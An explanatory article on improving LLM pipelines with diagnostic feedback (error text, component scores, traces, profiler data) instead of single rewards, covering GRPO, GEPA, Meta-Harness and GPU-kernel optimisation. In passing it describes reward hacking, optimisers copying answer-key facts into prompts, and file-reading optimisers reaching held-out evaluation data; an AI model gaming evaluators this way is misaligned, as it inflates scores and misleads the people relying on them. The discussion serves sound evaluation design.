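# Training LLM pipelines on diagnostic feedback instead of a single reward

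## What a single reward leaves out

An LLM pipeline, also called a "compound AI system", combines one or more calls to a large language model (LLM) with ordinary code and tools such as a search engine. Examples include a support bot that looks up an order before drafting a reply and a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. Developers improve a pipeline by running it on tasks, judging the results, and changing the instructions, the code, or the model itself. Software now does much of this work, often using only a scalar reward, which is a single number per attempt, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Diagnostic feedback is anything else from the judging step that helps explain why an attempt succeeded or failed, such as an error message, a separate score for each component, or a written critique.

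### A two-step question-answering pipeline

HotpotQA is a dataset of about 113,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on automatic prompt rewriting, test their method on a pipeline for these questions. A slightly trimmed version (theirs summarises twice) runs like this:

1. Code sends the question, word for word, to a Wikipedia search.
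2. A language model summarises the articles that come back.
3. A language model reads the question and the summary and writes a second query, and code runs that search too.
4. A language model reads the material from both searches and answers.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each contain a module, which is one language-model call with its own prompt, inputs and outputs. A module's prompt can start simple. Agrawal and colleagues started the query writer with a one-sentence instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

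Suppose a pipeline is asked for the total population of the island group that contains a small parish in Madeira. The first search finds the parish, and the summary gives the parish's population. The next query should be about the Madeira archipelago, but the query writer paraphrases the original question. The second search therefore returns the same article, and the last module answers with the parish's population. The mistake is realistic, since the prompt that Agrawal and colleagues' method eventually wrote for the query writer includes a warning against almost exactly this.

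The evaluator is whatever judges the result, such as tests, a metric, a person or another language model. Here it compares the answer with a stored one and returns 0. A rollout is one run of the pipeline on one task, including its evaluation. The execution trace records the rollout, including every module's input and output, every tool call and its result, and any errors. It may also include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. If the query writer wrote, before its query, that the question was about the parish, the reasoning trace would show where the error occurred.

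The execution trace shows that the query writer failed. Credit assignment means working out which module, step or token (a word or part of one) caused a result. The reward of 0 is not enough for this, because a poor search index, a careless summary or a misreading in the last step would have produced the same 0.

### Learning from scores alone

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. A standard method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several attempts at the same task with one another. The trainer samples a group of rollouts,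 subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the rollout then gets that same advantage. Training makes these tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight rollouts on the Madeira question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the trainer treats the whole run as one sequence, the tokens of a good summary in a wrong rollout get the same −0.58 as the tokens of the bad query after it. The method still works on average, because good summaries appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones, and the undeserved penalties cancel over many groups.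 Agrawal and colleagues say this typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts for a new task, and they cite recent projects that used hundreds of thousands.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step. The trainer normalises these scores and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. Tokens in different steps can therefore receive different credit, but the feedback on each step is still only a number.

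The serious problem occurs when all eight rollouts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean, the differences from the mean, and the standard deviation are all 0 too. The advantage formula then gives 0/0, which standard GRPO sets to 0. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on increasing exploration in this kind of training, proves that the reward-driven part of the gradient is then exactly zero, whatever the model's weights. The model can still change only through an optional penalty for drifting from a reference version of itself, which is unrelated to the task. This is true even if the rollouts failed in different ways, for example if five paraphrased the question, two found the right article but misread it, and one crashed. Eight successes also produce no reward-driven gradient, but that matters less.

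If a group has N independent rollouts, each with probability p of success, the chance that all its rewards agree is p^N + (1−p)^N. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula to analyse a similar collapse in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. With eight rollouts and a success rate of one half, the rewards all agree in fewer than 1 group in 100. At a success rate of 10% they agree in 43% of groups, and at 1% in 92%, so GRPO most often learns nothing on the tasks a pipeline most needs to learn.

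*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the missing signal from groups with identical rewards more favorably, as a natural curriculum in which training concentrates on tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where some attempts succeed and some fail. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several workarounds. DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and resamples them. GRESO tries to predict which tasks will give such groups and skips them. RL-ZVP recovers some signal from these groups by using how uncertain the model was at each token. DAPO and GRESO save computing time, but none of the three methods uses the reason a rollout failed.

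### The information argument

*STRIDE* (2026), a paper on step-by-step written feedback, formally limits how much a reward can convey. Let R be the reward and Z the guidance an ideal teacher would give about the correct steps. The mutual information I(R;Z), which measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about Z, cannot exceed H(R), the entropy of the reward. For a pass/fail reward, H(R) is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If a pipeline succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the reward provides an average of about 0.08 bits per rollout.

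A finer scale lets a reward carry more information, but only about how good the result was. A score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry over 6 bits. Stanford AI Lab's blog post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's shavings and ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down 4/5. The baker learns that this cake was better than a 3, but learns nothing about the cherries. The post adds that a score at every step would help show when a problem occurred, but not what it was.

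Its second example comes from drug design. Two candidate molecules get rewards of 5.037 and 4.236, but the higher-scoring one binds the target protein less well. A breakdown of chemical properties suggests this is because it lacks a basic amine, the group that bonds the other molecule to the protein. A chemist with the breakdown would try adding an amine to the first molecule, whereas the two rewards alone don't show what to change.

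This information often takes no extra work to obtain, because the evaluator already computed it while producing the score. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish the execution trace, which the pipeline produces, from what they call the evaluation trace, which is the text the evaluator produces before it assigns a reward. For example, a compiler prints an error message, which the evaluator then converts to a 0. In the question-answering pipeline, the evaluator has a list of the articles each question requires, so it can report which ones are still missing after every search. On the Madeira question, it would report that the archipelago's article was missing after the second search, which would immediately suggest that the query writer was at fault.

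Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* offers some indirect evidence that a model absorbs little information from reward-only training. LoRA leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. If that count is roughly right, a tiny add-on should have room for everything the training can teach. The smallest possible add-on, with about 3 million parameters, matched the results of training all the model's weights. Supervised learning, in which the model learns from example text, arguably supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, or about a thousand times more per token when attempts are long. The experiment fits the bit count well, but it does not show that extra bits would have taught the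 model anything useful about mathematics.

### Why more text is not always more help

Reward-only training works far better than the number of bits in a reward would suggest. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, reinforcement learning in practice beats training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation gives a signal on every token. Reinforcement learning can also produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, according to the essay. Its proposed explanation is that the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the many bits from imitation concern predicting incidental words.

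The essay reports no experiments of its own, and it states that a few well-aimed bits suffice only when the model is already close to competent, because the model must sometimes succeed before rewards can teach it anything. A single reward therefore still teaches the model nothing when every attempt fails. The essay does undermine the step from "more bits" to "more learning", and the formal argument has the same gap, because entropy is only an upper limit on how much useful information feedback can contain. A thousand random words, for example, have high entropy but contain no information about a bad search query.

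A longer message from the evaluator helps only if it is relevant, correct and usable by whatever does the learning. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) found that relevance mattered when they trained models on written feedback about programming problems. Accuracy reached 48.3% when the feedback combined the program's output with a successful solution from the model itself, where one existed. It fell to 44.5% when they also included the model's original attempt. The extra text biased the model towards what it had already written and reduced its exploration of alternatives.

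How well a model can use feedback depends on the model and on how it is trained. The same method beat GRPO on larger models but lost to it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which Hübotter and colleagues connect to small models being worse at learning from text in their context. Song and colleagues tried the obvious training set-up, in which a model makes an attempt, reads a critique and tries again, and ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both attempts. The second attempts improved but the first hardly did, so most of the feedback's value was lost for a user who wants a good answer straight away, without a critic.

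A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. On the Madeira question, a score of 0 doesn't identify which module failed, but a confident, mistaken critique of the summary will lead the optimiser to rewrite a prompt that was working.

### Forms and origins of diagnostic feedback

Diagnostic feedback comes in several forms, and a single evaluator may return more than one. The error in the table below comes from Hübotter and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues used the profiler measurement when generating low-level code for AMD chips. The other examples come from the Madeira question.

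| Form | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component scores | Separate numbers for parts of the task or of the pipeline | One of two required articles found after the second search |
| Error text | Messages from compilers, tests or tools | Division by zero at line 73, with the input that caused it |
| Profiler data | Measurements of where time, memory or hardware capacity goes | The share of a chip's vector capacity that the code uses |
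| Traces | The steps of the rollout and any written reasoning | The second query and the articles it returned |
| Critiques | A written judgement of what is wrong, often with a suggested fix | The query repeats the question; search for the archipelago instead |

Feedback also differs in where it comes from. Feedback from the environment, such as a compiler or a search engine, is usually easy to collect and repeatable, but it covers only what the tool measures. People can judge things that no program checks. Agrawal and colleagues suggest attaching graders' written explanations to training examples, so that one expert comment can serve many rollouts. A language model acting as an evaluator, called an LLM judge, can write critiques at scale, but it can be fluent and wrong. The system can also provide its own feedback, through its reasoning traces or criticism of its own work. This risks reward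 hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better.

A critique from an expert and a critique from the pipeline can look identical, so it is useful to record where each piece of feedback came from. Whether the source will still be available when the pipeline is in use also matters. Song and colleagues point out that a deployed system can often still run code and read the errors, whereas most human feedback is available only during training.

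### Changing text or changing weights

Feedback on the Madeira failure could lead to changes in the pipeline's prompts or code, or in the model's weights. A developer, or a program acting for one, could add an instruction to the query writer's prompt to look for the wider region, or change the code so that the second search skips articles already retrieved. Alternatively, a trainer could adjust the model's weights until it writes better queries with the old one-sentence prompt.

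Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) organise a survey of the field around this difference. A model can revise prompts, tools and the surrounding code directly from language, by reading a complaint and editing the offending text. People can inspect the result, and the approach works with commercial models whose weights are closed. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages older skills. Developers have traditionally trained weights on demonstrations, rewards or large bodies of text, through a loss function (a formula that turns each output into a number to minimise). A sentence of criticism is none of these, so it has to be converted before it can change a weight, and Hübotter and colleagues' method is one recent way to do that.

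Early methods mostly used feedback to revise text. In 2023, Reflexion and Self-Refine had a model try again with material from its previous attempts in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues describe this approach as changing the context while the model stays the same. The same year, Pryzant and colleagues used criticism of the prompt itself to improve it, and called their method "gradient descent", in quotation marks because it edited words. Stanford AI Lab groups Self-Refine and this prompt editor with the later systems Trace and TextGrad, as methods in which a model proposes something, receives a critique and revises. Trace and TextGrad now serve mainly as baselines for newer optimisers such as GEPA, which has a model read traces and feedback to diagnose failures and propose new prompts, a process known as reflection.

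Researchers disagree about which repair to prefer. Lin and colleagues, who surveyed learning through text, think that much current work applies it in the wrong place. They consider reinforcement learning much better when a program can verify the answer, and see more promise for text in systems that keep learning from users' corrections. Agrawal and colleagues argue the opposite for verifiable tasks, based on direct comparisons with GRPO. Part of the disagreement comes from different rollout budgets. Agrawal and colleagues study learning from a limited number of expensive rollouts, where the system has to learn as much as possible from each failure. A trainer with hundreds of thousands of cheap rollouts can rely on averaging to assign credit, provided that some of the attempts succeed.

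## Deciding what the evaluator should return

The evaluator for the question-answering pipeline can be a single line of code that returns 1 or 0. The optimiser, the program that proposes changes to the pipeline, gets more information than this only if a developer rewrites the evaluator to return it.

### A score and side information

GEPA takes two functions from the developer. The metric returns a number from 0 to 1, and the feedback function returns the same number along with text. GEPA calls the feedback function on small batches of training tasks to supply material for reflection. On validation tasks it calls only the metric, because choosing between prompts requires only scores. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation uses most of GEPA's rollouts. A developer who wants expensive feedback, such as critiques from a large model, therefore pays for it on only a minority of rollouts.

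Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *optimize_anything*, extend this interface from prompts to any text that a program can score, including code, agent designs and vector drawings. The evaluator takes a candidate text x and, if there is a dataset, an example e. It returns a pair:

f(x, e) = (s(x, e), ι(x, e))

Here s is the score and ι is the side information, a dictionary of any diagnostics the developer chooses to include. For a program, it might contain the error output, printed output and running time. Entries can also be separate scores, execution traces, or images if the model accepts them. Side information is optional, and a setting in optimize_anything captures whatever the evaluator already prints, so a first version takes little work.

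### Building a feedback record

On the failed Madeira question, a score-only record has one line:

```
score: 0
```

A developer can expand the evaluator's output in stages, starting with the information it already uses to compute the score. The evaluator needed both the pipeline's answer and the stored one to produce this 0, so it can return both. It can also check the articles each search returned against HotpotQA's list of required articles. Neither step requires more model calls.

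The next stage is to split the score by component or criterion, because a combined score can hide opposite failures. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026), a paper on improving the code around language models, measures safety as the average of how often a system refuses unsafe requests and how often it helps with harmless ones. A system that refuses everything and a system that refuses nothing both score 0.5, but they need opposite corrections, and the two separate rates show which one to make. A developer can still rank candidates by a single number. *MoMHa* uses a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and token use for ranking, but its optimiser reads all three values for every example.

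The next thing to return is the reason for each failure. One of GEPA's test sets, IFBench, checks whether responses obey precise instructions, such as answering only "yes" or "no". Agrawal and colleagues wrote a feedback function for it that lists the instructions a response followed and the ones it broke. A string comparison can't show why the Madeira answer is wrong. A person or an LLM judge could explain it, but the list of missing articles gives nearly the same information without the extra work.

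If the evaluator has access to intermediate steps, it should attach feedback to the relevant module. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues' function gives the modules at each stage a list of the articles missing at that stage. If a dataset doesn't list the required articles, the evaluator can still record what each module received and produced.

The last decision is what to withhold. Here the obvious candidate is the stored answer, which the optimiser could copy into a prompt. The full record might then look like this, with the actual texts in place of the descriptions:

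```
score: 0
answer_given: the parish's population
required_articles_found: 1 of 2

first_search
    found: the parish's article
    still_missing: Madeira archipelago
summariser
    output: the parish is in Madeira and has this population
query_writer
    input: the question and the summary
    output: the question again, in other words
second_search
    new_articles: none
    still_missing: Madeira archipelago
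answer_module
    input: the parish's article, twice
    output: the parish's population

errors: none
full_trace: runs/0412/trace.json
withheld: stored answer
```

Code can fill in every field from the trace, the answer comparison and the list of required articles, so no judge model is needed. The record shows that the summary mentioned Madeira and the query left it out, but it doesn't identify the step at fault.

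### Two score-only controls

To find out whether extra fields help, researchers can run a score-only control, which is identical to the main run except that the optimiser sees only the overall score. Agrawal and colleagues report two useful controls of this kind in the *optimize_anything* paper, and a third, on GPU code, in which the run with side information also did better.

The first control optimised a prompt on the Facility Support Analysis dataset, using an evaluator that returned only an overall score. In the main run, the evaluator also returned a separate score for each aspect of the response. The main run reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts, while the control needed about 600. The final test scores were 86.32 for the main run and 82.5 for the control.

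The control removed only numbers, so the result supports splitting the score but is not evidence for traces or written critiques. Sub-scores may also help optimize_anything select candidates, because it can keep one that is the best on any single metric even if its average is mediocre. Some of the gain could therefore come from better selection rather than better-informed revisions.

The other control used circle packing, where the optimiser writes a program that fits 26 circles into a square and tries to maximise the sum of their radii. The side information normally includes the circles' positions and radii, the size of any overlaps, any circles that cross the boundary, and a picture of the packing. With only the score, the search reached 93.96% of the best result.

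If the best result is the 2.636 that Agrawal and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, the control reached about 2.48. The starting program scored 0.98, so the score alone produced about nine-tenths of the improvement. This score is much more informative than the 0 on the Madeira question because it is continuous and changes with even small improvements. The last tenth still matters because competing methods have very similar scores on this problem. OpenEvolve, a rival optimiser, reached 2.6307 with 200 evaluations.

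Agrawal and colleagues also looked at how the optimiser used the diagnostics. When the diagnostics showed that the radii had collapsed, the optimiser switched to linear programming, which finds the best radii for a given set of centres. When the centres were badly placed, it switched to a method that also moves the centres. This plausibly explains why the diagnostics helped, but the control removed all of them together, so we can't tell whether the overlaps, the picture or something else made the difference. The paper doesn't give the number of repeated runs behind either control, and a four-point gap on Facility Support Analysis could be partly luck.

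### Raw traces or summaries

A full execution trace can be very long, so many optimisers work from a summary. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested what optimisers lose by doing this. A harness is the code around a model that controls what information is stored, retrieved and shown to it. The optimiser in the paper is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads files about earlier attempts and then rewrites the harness.

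For the comparison, the harness had to help a model classify text, such as predicting a criminal charge from the facts of a case or a disease from its symptoms. In every condition, the optimiser could read the earlier candidates' code and scores. In one, it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it could open the raw traces.

| What the optimiser could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy | Candidates that beat the model with no examples |
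|---|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% | 26 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% | 23 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% | 39 |

The median candidate found with full traces beat the best candidate from either other condition. Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries don't recover what the traces contain and may even hurt. The evidence that they hurt is weak, because with summaries the best accuracy fell by 2.6 points but the median rose slightly. The accuracies also appear to come from the search set, the tasks the optimiser was learning from. The harness they finally selected scored 48.6% on separate test data.

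Their logs from TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, suggest how traces help. The starting harness solved 64.4%. The optimiser's first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Code and scores alone were enough to show that both failures shared the new prompt, but the optimiser also attributed them to the agent deleting things it still needed. Its next candidate kept the bug fixes without the new prompt and scored 63.3%, which fits that diagnosis. A summary written before anyone suspected the cleanup instruction might easily have left out the deletions.

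Mukherjee and Tanjim found a much smaller effect when they replaced the traces with a single combined reward. The average score across ten domains fell only from 0.611 to 0.604. Capability was unchanged at 0.539, and the whole drop came from the three safety domains, where the score fell from 0.781 to 0.754. They attribute this to the optimiser receiving only one number, which doesn't show whether a change affected refusals or helpfulness. The resulting systems also used 640 tokens per example instead of 572.

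One likely reason for the smaller effect is that Mukherjee and Tanjim's optimiser started with written guidance for each domain, including useful strategies and common failures from earlier runs. This guidance may have already covered much of what was in the traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim also report a separate comparison on text classification, where accuracy was 57.0% with full traces and 41.0% with scores alone. These figures are so close to Lee and colleagues' best accuracies that it is safer not to count them as an independent replication.

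How the summary is made probably matters too. *EnactOpt* (2026), which improves harnesses for agents that act in a physical or simulated world, does the opposite of Meta-Harness and hides the raw traces from the optimiser. For every decision, a language model first checks whether the harness showed the agent the latest feedback faithfully, whether the agent used it properly, and what the action led to. Another call combines these reports into a summary with references to the relevant steps. This should preserve more than a general summary of the run, but *EnactOpt* acknowledges that the references don't verify the interpretations or guarantee that nothing is lost. If the first model misreads a step, the optimiser can't check the raw trace.

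### How much to show at once

Raw traces can be too long for any optimiser to use effectively in a single prompt. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in their largest setting produces up to 10 million tokens of logs, compared with about 8,000 for GEPA. Their optimiser therefore searches the files with ordinary command-line tools and opens those that look relevant. On TerminalBench-2, it read a median of 82 files per round, split almost equally between earlier code and traces. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, as coding agents improved, so a weaker optimiser may do better with a short record.

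When records are short, reading them accounts for little of the total cost. Agrawal and colleagues spent $144.70 on designing an agent for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Only $0.70 of that went on reading feedback and proposing changes, and the rest went on running the agent. Their optimiser uses just two or three examples at a time so that each revision can focus on a few problems.

More detail can also fail to help even when the model has room for it. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, had a language model improve programs that play eight Atari games. The model either revised the program after every move, using only the immediate reward, or saw a longer trace of play before each revision. The longer traces led to better results in four games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and worse results in the other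 four. Space Invaders involves delayed consequences, which a single move can't reveal. The comparison doesn't isolate trace length, though, because the two conditions also differed in how often the model revised the program.

Nie and colleagues also compared one, three and five examples per revision on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, keeping the number of revisions the same. Larger batches often improved results faster at first but then levelled off, and the best size depended on the task. Runs with five examples per revision used five times as much evidence as runs with one, yet they did not consistently produce better prompts. Extra text was also unhelpful in Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, where a model learned less when its feedback included its own failed attempt.

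A sensible compromise is to return a short record and keep the full trace in a file, as in the Madeira example. The optimiser can then use the numbers to choose which traces to read. Mukherjee and Tanjim instruct their optimiser to use a table of scores to find the examples that use the most tokens, and only then to open the traces and see which model call is responsible.

*AT-AT* (2026), a method for improving an agent's tools, provides some support for this arrangement. A version given only a digest of the traces, without the full trace files, did worse on airline and telecom tasks. That version also lacked an instruction to look for general improvements, so the missing files may not be the cause.

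If the optimiser will search through files, they need to be easy to search. Lee and colleagues recommend structured formats such as JSON, consistent file names, and a small command-line tool that lists the best candidates and compares any two. They present this as advice from engineering experience and did not test it.

### Domain knowledge and leaked answers

Designing good feedback requires knowledge of the task. Agrawal and colleagues concede that the gains they report came from side information designed by experts, and that a developer who uses optimize_anything needs expertise in the domain instead of expertise in optimisation. For example, their evaluator for a cloud-scheduling problem returned a timeline of when cheap machines were available and which machines the program had used, which a developer would have to know to include. The score-only controls compare expert diagnostics with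 no diagnostics, so they don't show how much a developer who knows little about the problem would gain.

Some of the expertise can come from documents. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write low-level chip code, the feedback function looked up relevant passages in technical manuals based on compiler errors.

Feedback can also contain too much of the answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the optimize_anything evaluator returns the correct answer along with the model's reasoning. GEPA instructs the model that rewrites prompts to find all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples and put it in the new prompt, which makes it likely to copy the answer too. This instruction is useful for facts such as a formatting rule that applies to every task, but copying the answer to one training question raises the training score without helping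 on new questions.

The optimised prompt for the query writer includes copied material as specific as "Madeira archipelago population in 2011", which it gives as an example of a good query. This is probably harmless as an illustration of searching for the wider region. But if the evaluator had returned the population itself, the same process could have put that number in the prompt.

Irrelevant facts can also do harm. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmful additions to a prompt and found that some trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME problems from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with a placeholder instead of an answer, apparently because the trivia led it to misread the formatting instruction. Facts copied by accident are unlikely to be this harmful, but they can still do some harm.

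For each field in the record, a developer can ask whether it would help with a different question. The stored answer would not, but the name of the missing article is less clear-cut. It also comes from the answer key, yet it lets the optimiser infer that the missing article covers a wider region, which is useful for other questions. A count of missing articles would not allow that inference. Developers don't need this test for tasks like circle packing, where the program has only one problem to solve.

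Whatever the training feedback contains, the optimiser must not see the held-out set of tasks used to measure the final result. In the GEPA experiments, optimisers could read the training tasks and their answers but received only scores from the validation tasks. An optimiser that can open files needs stricter limits, because it may find any evaluation data stored where it has access. When *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation, ran Meta-Harness for comparison, it gave candidate harnesses read-only diagnostic tools and blocked access to the evaluation examples and reference labels.

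Lee and colleagues usually keep test results from their optimiser too, but on TerminalBench-2 they ran both the search and the final evaluation on the same 89 tasks. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. Instead, they inspected the evolved code by hand and searched it for text copied from particular tasks. Those checks can catch a leaked answer, but not a harness that happens to suit these 89 tasks.

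## Using profiling data

When the goal is a faster or cheaper program, the score is usually a total, such as running time or money spent, and doesn't show which part of the program to change. A profiler measures the program as it runs and gives a more detailed breakdown, such as how long each step takes, how much data it moves and how busy the processor is.

Most studies that give profiling data to language models concern GPU kernels, the small programs that do parallel calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, has well-tuned kernels for common operations. The model usually has to write a kernel that produces the same output as PyTorch's in less time.

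### What a profiler records

The simplest useful profile is a list of steps and how long each one takes. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) gives a 7-billion-parameter model the PyTorch operations that take the most GPU time. It adds a rule to leave matrix multiplication to the GPU maker's libraries and to combine the quicker steps around it instead.

A list like this shows where the time goes but not why a step is slow, which takes more detailed measurements. Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, use three levels of data about kernels for NVIDIA GPUs:

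| Level | What it records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | A timeline of kernel launches, data transfers and waits | The GPU sits idle between many tiny kernels |
| One kernel | Hardware counters for memory traffic, arithmetic, active threads and stalls | Threads spend most of their time waiting for memory |
| Machine instructions | The instructions that the compiler produced | The kernel never uses the chip's matrix-multiplication units |

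The counters in the middle row come from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute. It runs the same kernel several times and collects different measurements on each pass, according to *KEET* (2026), a paper on explaining kernel performance with language models. Collecting more counters can therefore slow profiling.

### A worked example

Suppose a kernel adds two arrays of 100 million 32-bit numbers and takes 4 ms. Each number occupies 4 bytes, so the kernel has to read 800 MB and write 400 MB, or 1.2 GB in total. If the GPU's memory can transfer 900 GB/s, the kernel needs at least:

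1.2 GB / 900 GB/s = 1.33 ms

The 100 million additions take only 0.01 ms on a GPU that can do 10 trillion per second, a tiny fraction of the 4 ms total. The kernel is using a third of the available bandwidth, so the problem is probably memory access rather than arithmetic. Diagnosing this requires knowing the amount of data and the hardware's limits as well as the total time.

A counter for actual memory traffic can narrow down the cause. If the memory is running at nearly full speed, the kernel must be moving about three times as much data as necessary. This often happens when neighbouring threads read scattered addresses, because the hardware fetches whole blocks and most of each block goes unused. The fix is to rearrange the reads. If the memory is idle much of the time, the kernel probably has too few requests in progress and needs more threads or larger reads.

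Other operations have the opposite bottleneck. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* works out the limits for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms, but moving the data takes only about 0.03 ms. The general rule is:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

Gai and colleagues use this comparison to decide what advice to give. If arithmetic is the limit, their system leaves out advice about memory.

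### Kernel generation without hardware counters

*KernelBench* (2025) is a set of PyTorch tasks for testing how well models write fast kernels. When it came out, models given a single attempt beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Agrawal and colleagues later ran optimize_anything on 31 of its operations, using a V100 GPU. The system improved the prompt that generates the kernels and could test many candidates. 87% of the kernels matched or beat PyTorch, 48% were at least 10% faster, and 25% were at least 20% faster.

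One of the best kernels made layer normalisation, a common step in neural networks, 3.32 times faster. Among other changes, it loads four numbers per memory transaction instead of one, which is the kind of change needed in the array example.

The side information consisted of compiler errors with line numbers, failed tests with the actual and expected outputs, relevant passages from NVIDIA's documentation, and the speedup over PyTorch. It did not include hardware counters, so the optimiser was given each kernel's speedup but no direct measurement of what was slowing it down.

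Agrawal and colleagues also ran score-only controls, both when optimising each kernel separately and when optimising several together so that a technique found for one kernel could be tried on others.

| Optimisation | Measure | With side information | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | Kernels at least 1.1 times faster | 32.3% | 12.9% |
| Singly | Mean speedup | 4.11× | 1.15× |
| Jointly | Kernels at least 1.1 times faster | 40% | 0% |
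| Jointly | Mean speedup | 1.15× | 1.03× |

The percentages come from only 31 kernels, so 32.3% is ten kernels and 12.9% is four. The joint comparison appears to use ten kernels, which would make the result four against none. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.13 and 0.09 for the two comparisons, respectively, so neither difference is conclusive alone, although both favour side information.

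The mean of 4.11× is an even less reliable guide to a typical kernel. If it is an ordinary average over all 31 kernels, the ten that passed the 1.1× threshold must average more than 10×, because the other 21 contribute at most 1.1× each. A few very fast kernels could be raising the mean this much. Speedups that large are possible when the PyTorch code is inefficient, but they are also a common sign of a faulty measurement.

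As with circle packing, the control removed all the side information at once. Compiler errors are a likely source of the gain, since a kernel that doesn't compile has no running time to learn from.

### Adding hardware counters

*Less is more* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested hardware counters more directly. The study gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, one chance to rewrite each of 48 KernelBench kernels, and varied only the profiling data provided. The speedup was 1.197× with no profiling data and 1.215× with a randomly chosen set of counters, almost no improvement. It rose to 1.314× with the best fixed set and 1.379× with a set chosen for each kernel.

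The system chooses counters with a decision tree. It first measures how busy the processor and memory are, then uses the results to decide what to measure next. A language model proposed changes to the tree in advance, using a separate collection of kernels, and the system kept a change only if it led to faster kernels.

The speedup rose from 1.299× with two counters to 1.370× with four, then fell to 1.261× with six and 1.231× with eight. Wang and colleagues chose the additional counters at random, so eight well-chosen counters might not cause the same drop.

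Their evidence that different kernels need different counters is weaker. They tried four sets of counters on 128 kernels and kept the fastest result for each kernel. This gave 1.429×, compared with 1.332× for the best single set. But taking the best of four attempts would improve the result even if the counters made no difference. Each set was also best on a similar number of kernels (23 to 31), as one would expect from chance.

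The decision tree is a fairer test because it chooses before seeing the result, but it beat the fixed set by only 5%. The fixed set scored 1.314× in one comparison and 1.219× in another, so the choice of kernels or random variation may matter as much as the tree.

Gai and colleagues found that raw profiling counters can be worse than no profiling feedback. On 42 KernelBench tasks, they compared no profiling feedback, about 50 raw Nsight Compute counters, and their full system, which turns measurements into advice.

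| Feedback | Tasks solved | Speedup, with unsolved tasks counted as 1.0× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 3.35× |
| Raw counters | 36 | 1.77× |
| Full system | 42 | 4.00× |

The full system uses 15 small analysis programs, each with a threshold and a set of recommendations. For example, a raw counter might show that a kernel uses only 6% of the GPU's capacity for active threads. The analysis program would identify the kernel's use of shared memory as the cause and recommend another way to combine the threads' results. Gai and colleagues think raw counters hurt results because the model optimizes numbers that have little effect on running time.

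The benefit of interpretation is harder to judge. The speedups are geometric means, so the 32 tasks solved without feedback must have averaged about 4.9× to give 3.35× overall, while the full system averaged 4.0× on all 42. The ten unsolved tasks may have been harder, but at least some of the full system's advantage comes from producing more working kernels rather than faster ones. The full system also had timeline and instruction data that the raw-counter version lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretation.

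*CudaForge* (2025) supports giving a model a short, interpreted profile. One model writes kernels, and another turns errors and selected profiling counters into feedback. The share of correct kernels was 97.6% whether the second model gave feedback on errors alone or also gave advice based on profiling. *CudaForge* attributes most of the improvement in speed to that advice, and reports that selected counters worked better than the full set.

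Profiling also requires a working kernel. In *SpecGen* (2026), only 36.3% of one model's optimisation attempts and 40.7% of another's, across ten tasks, produced a kernel that passed the tests and could be profiled. For most attempts, then, the optimiser has to learn from compiler errors, crashes or wrong outputs.

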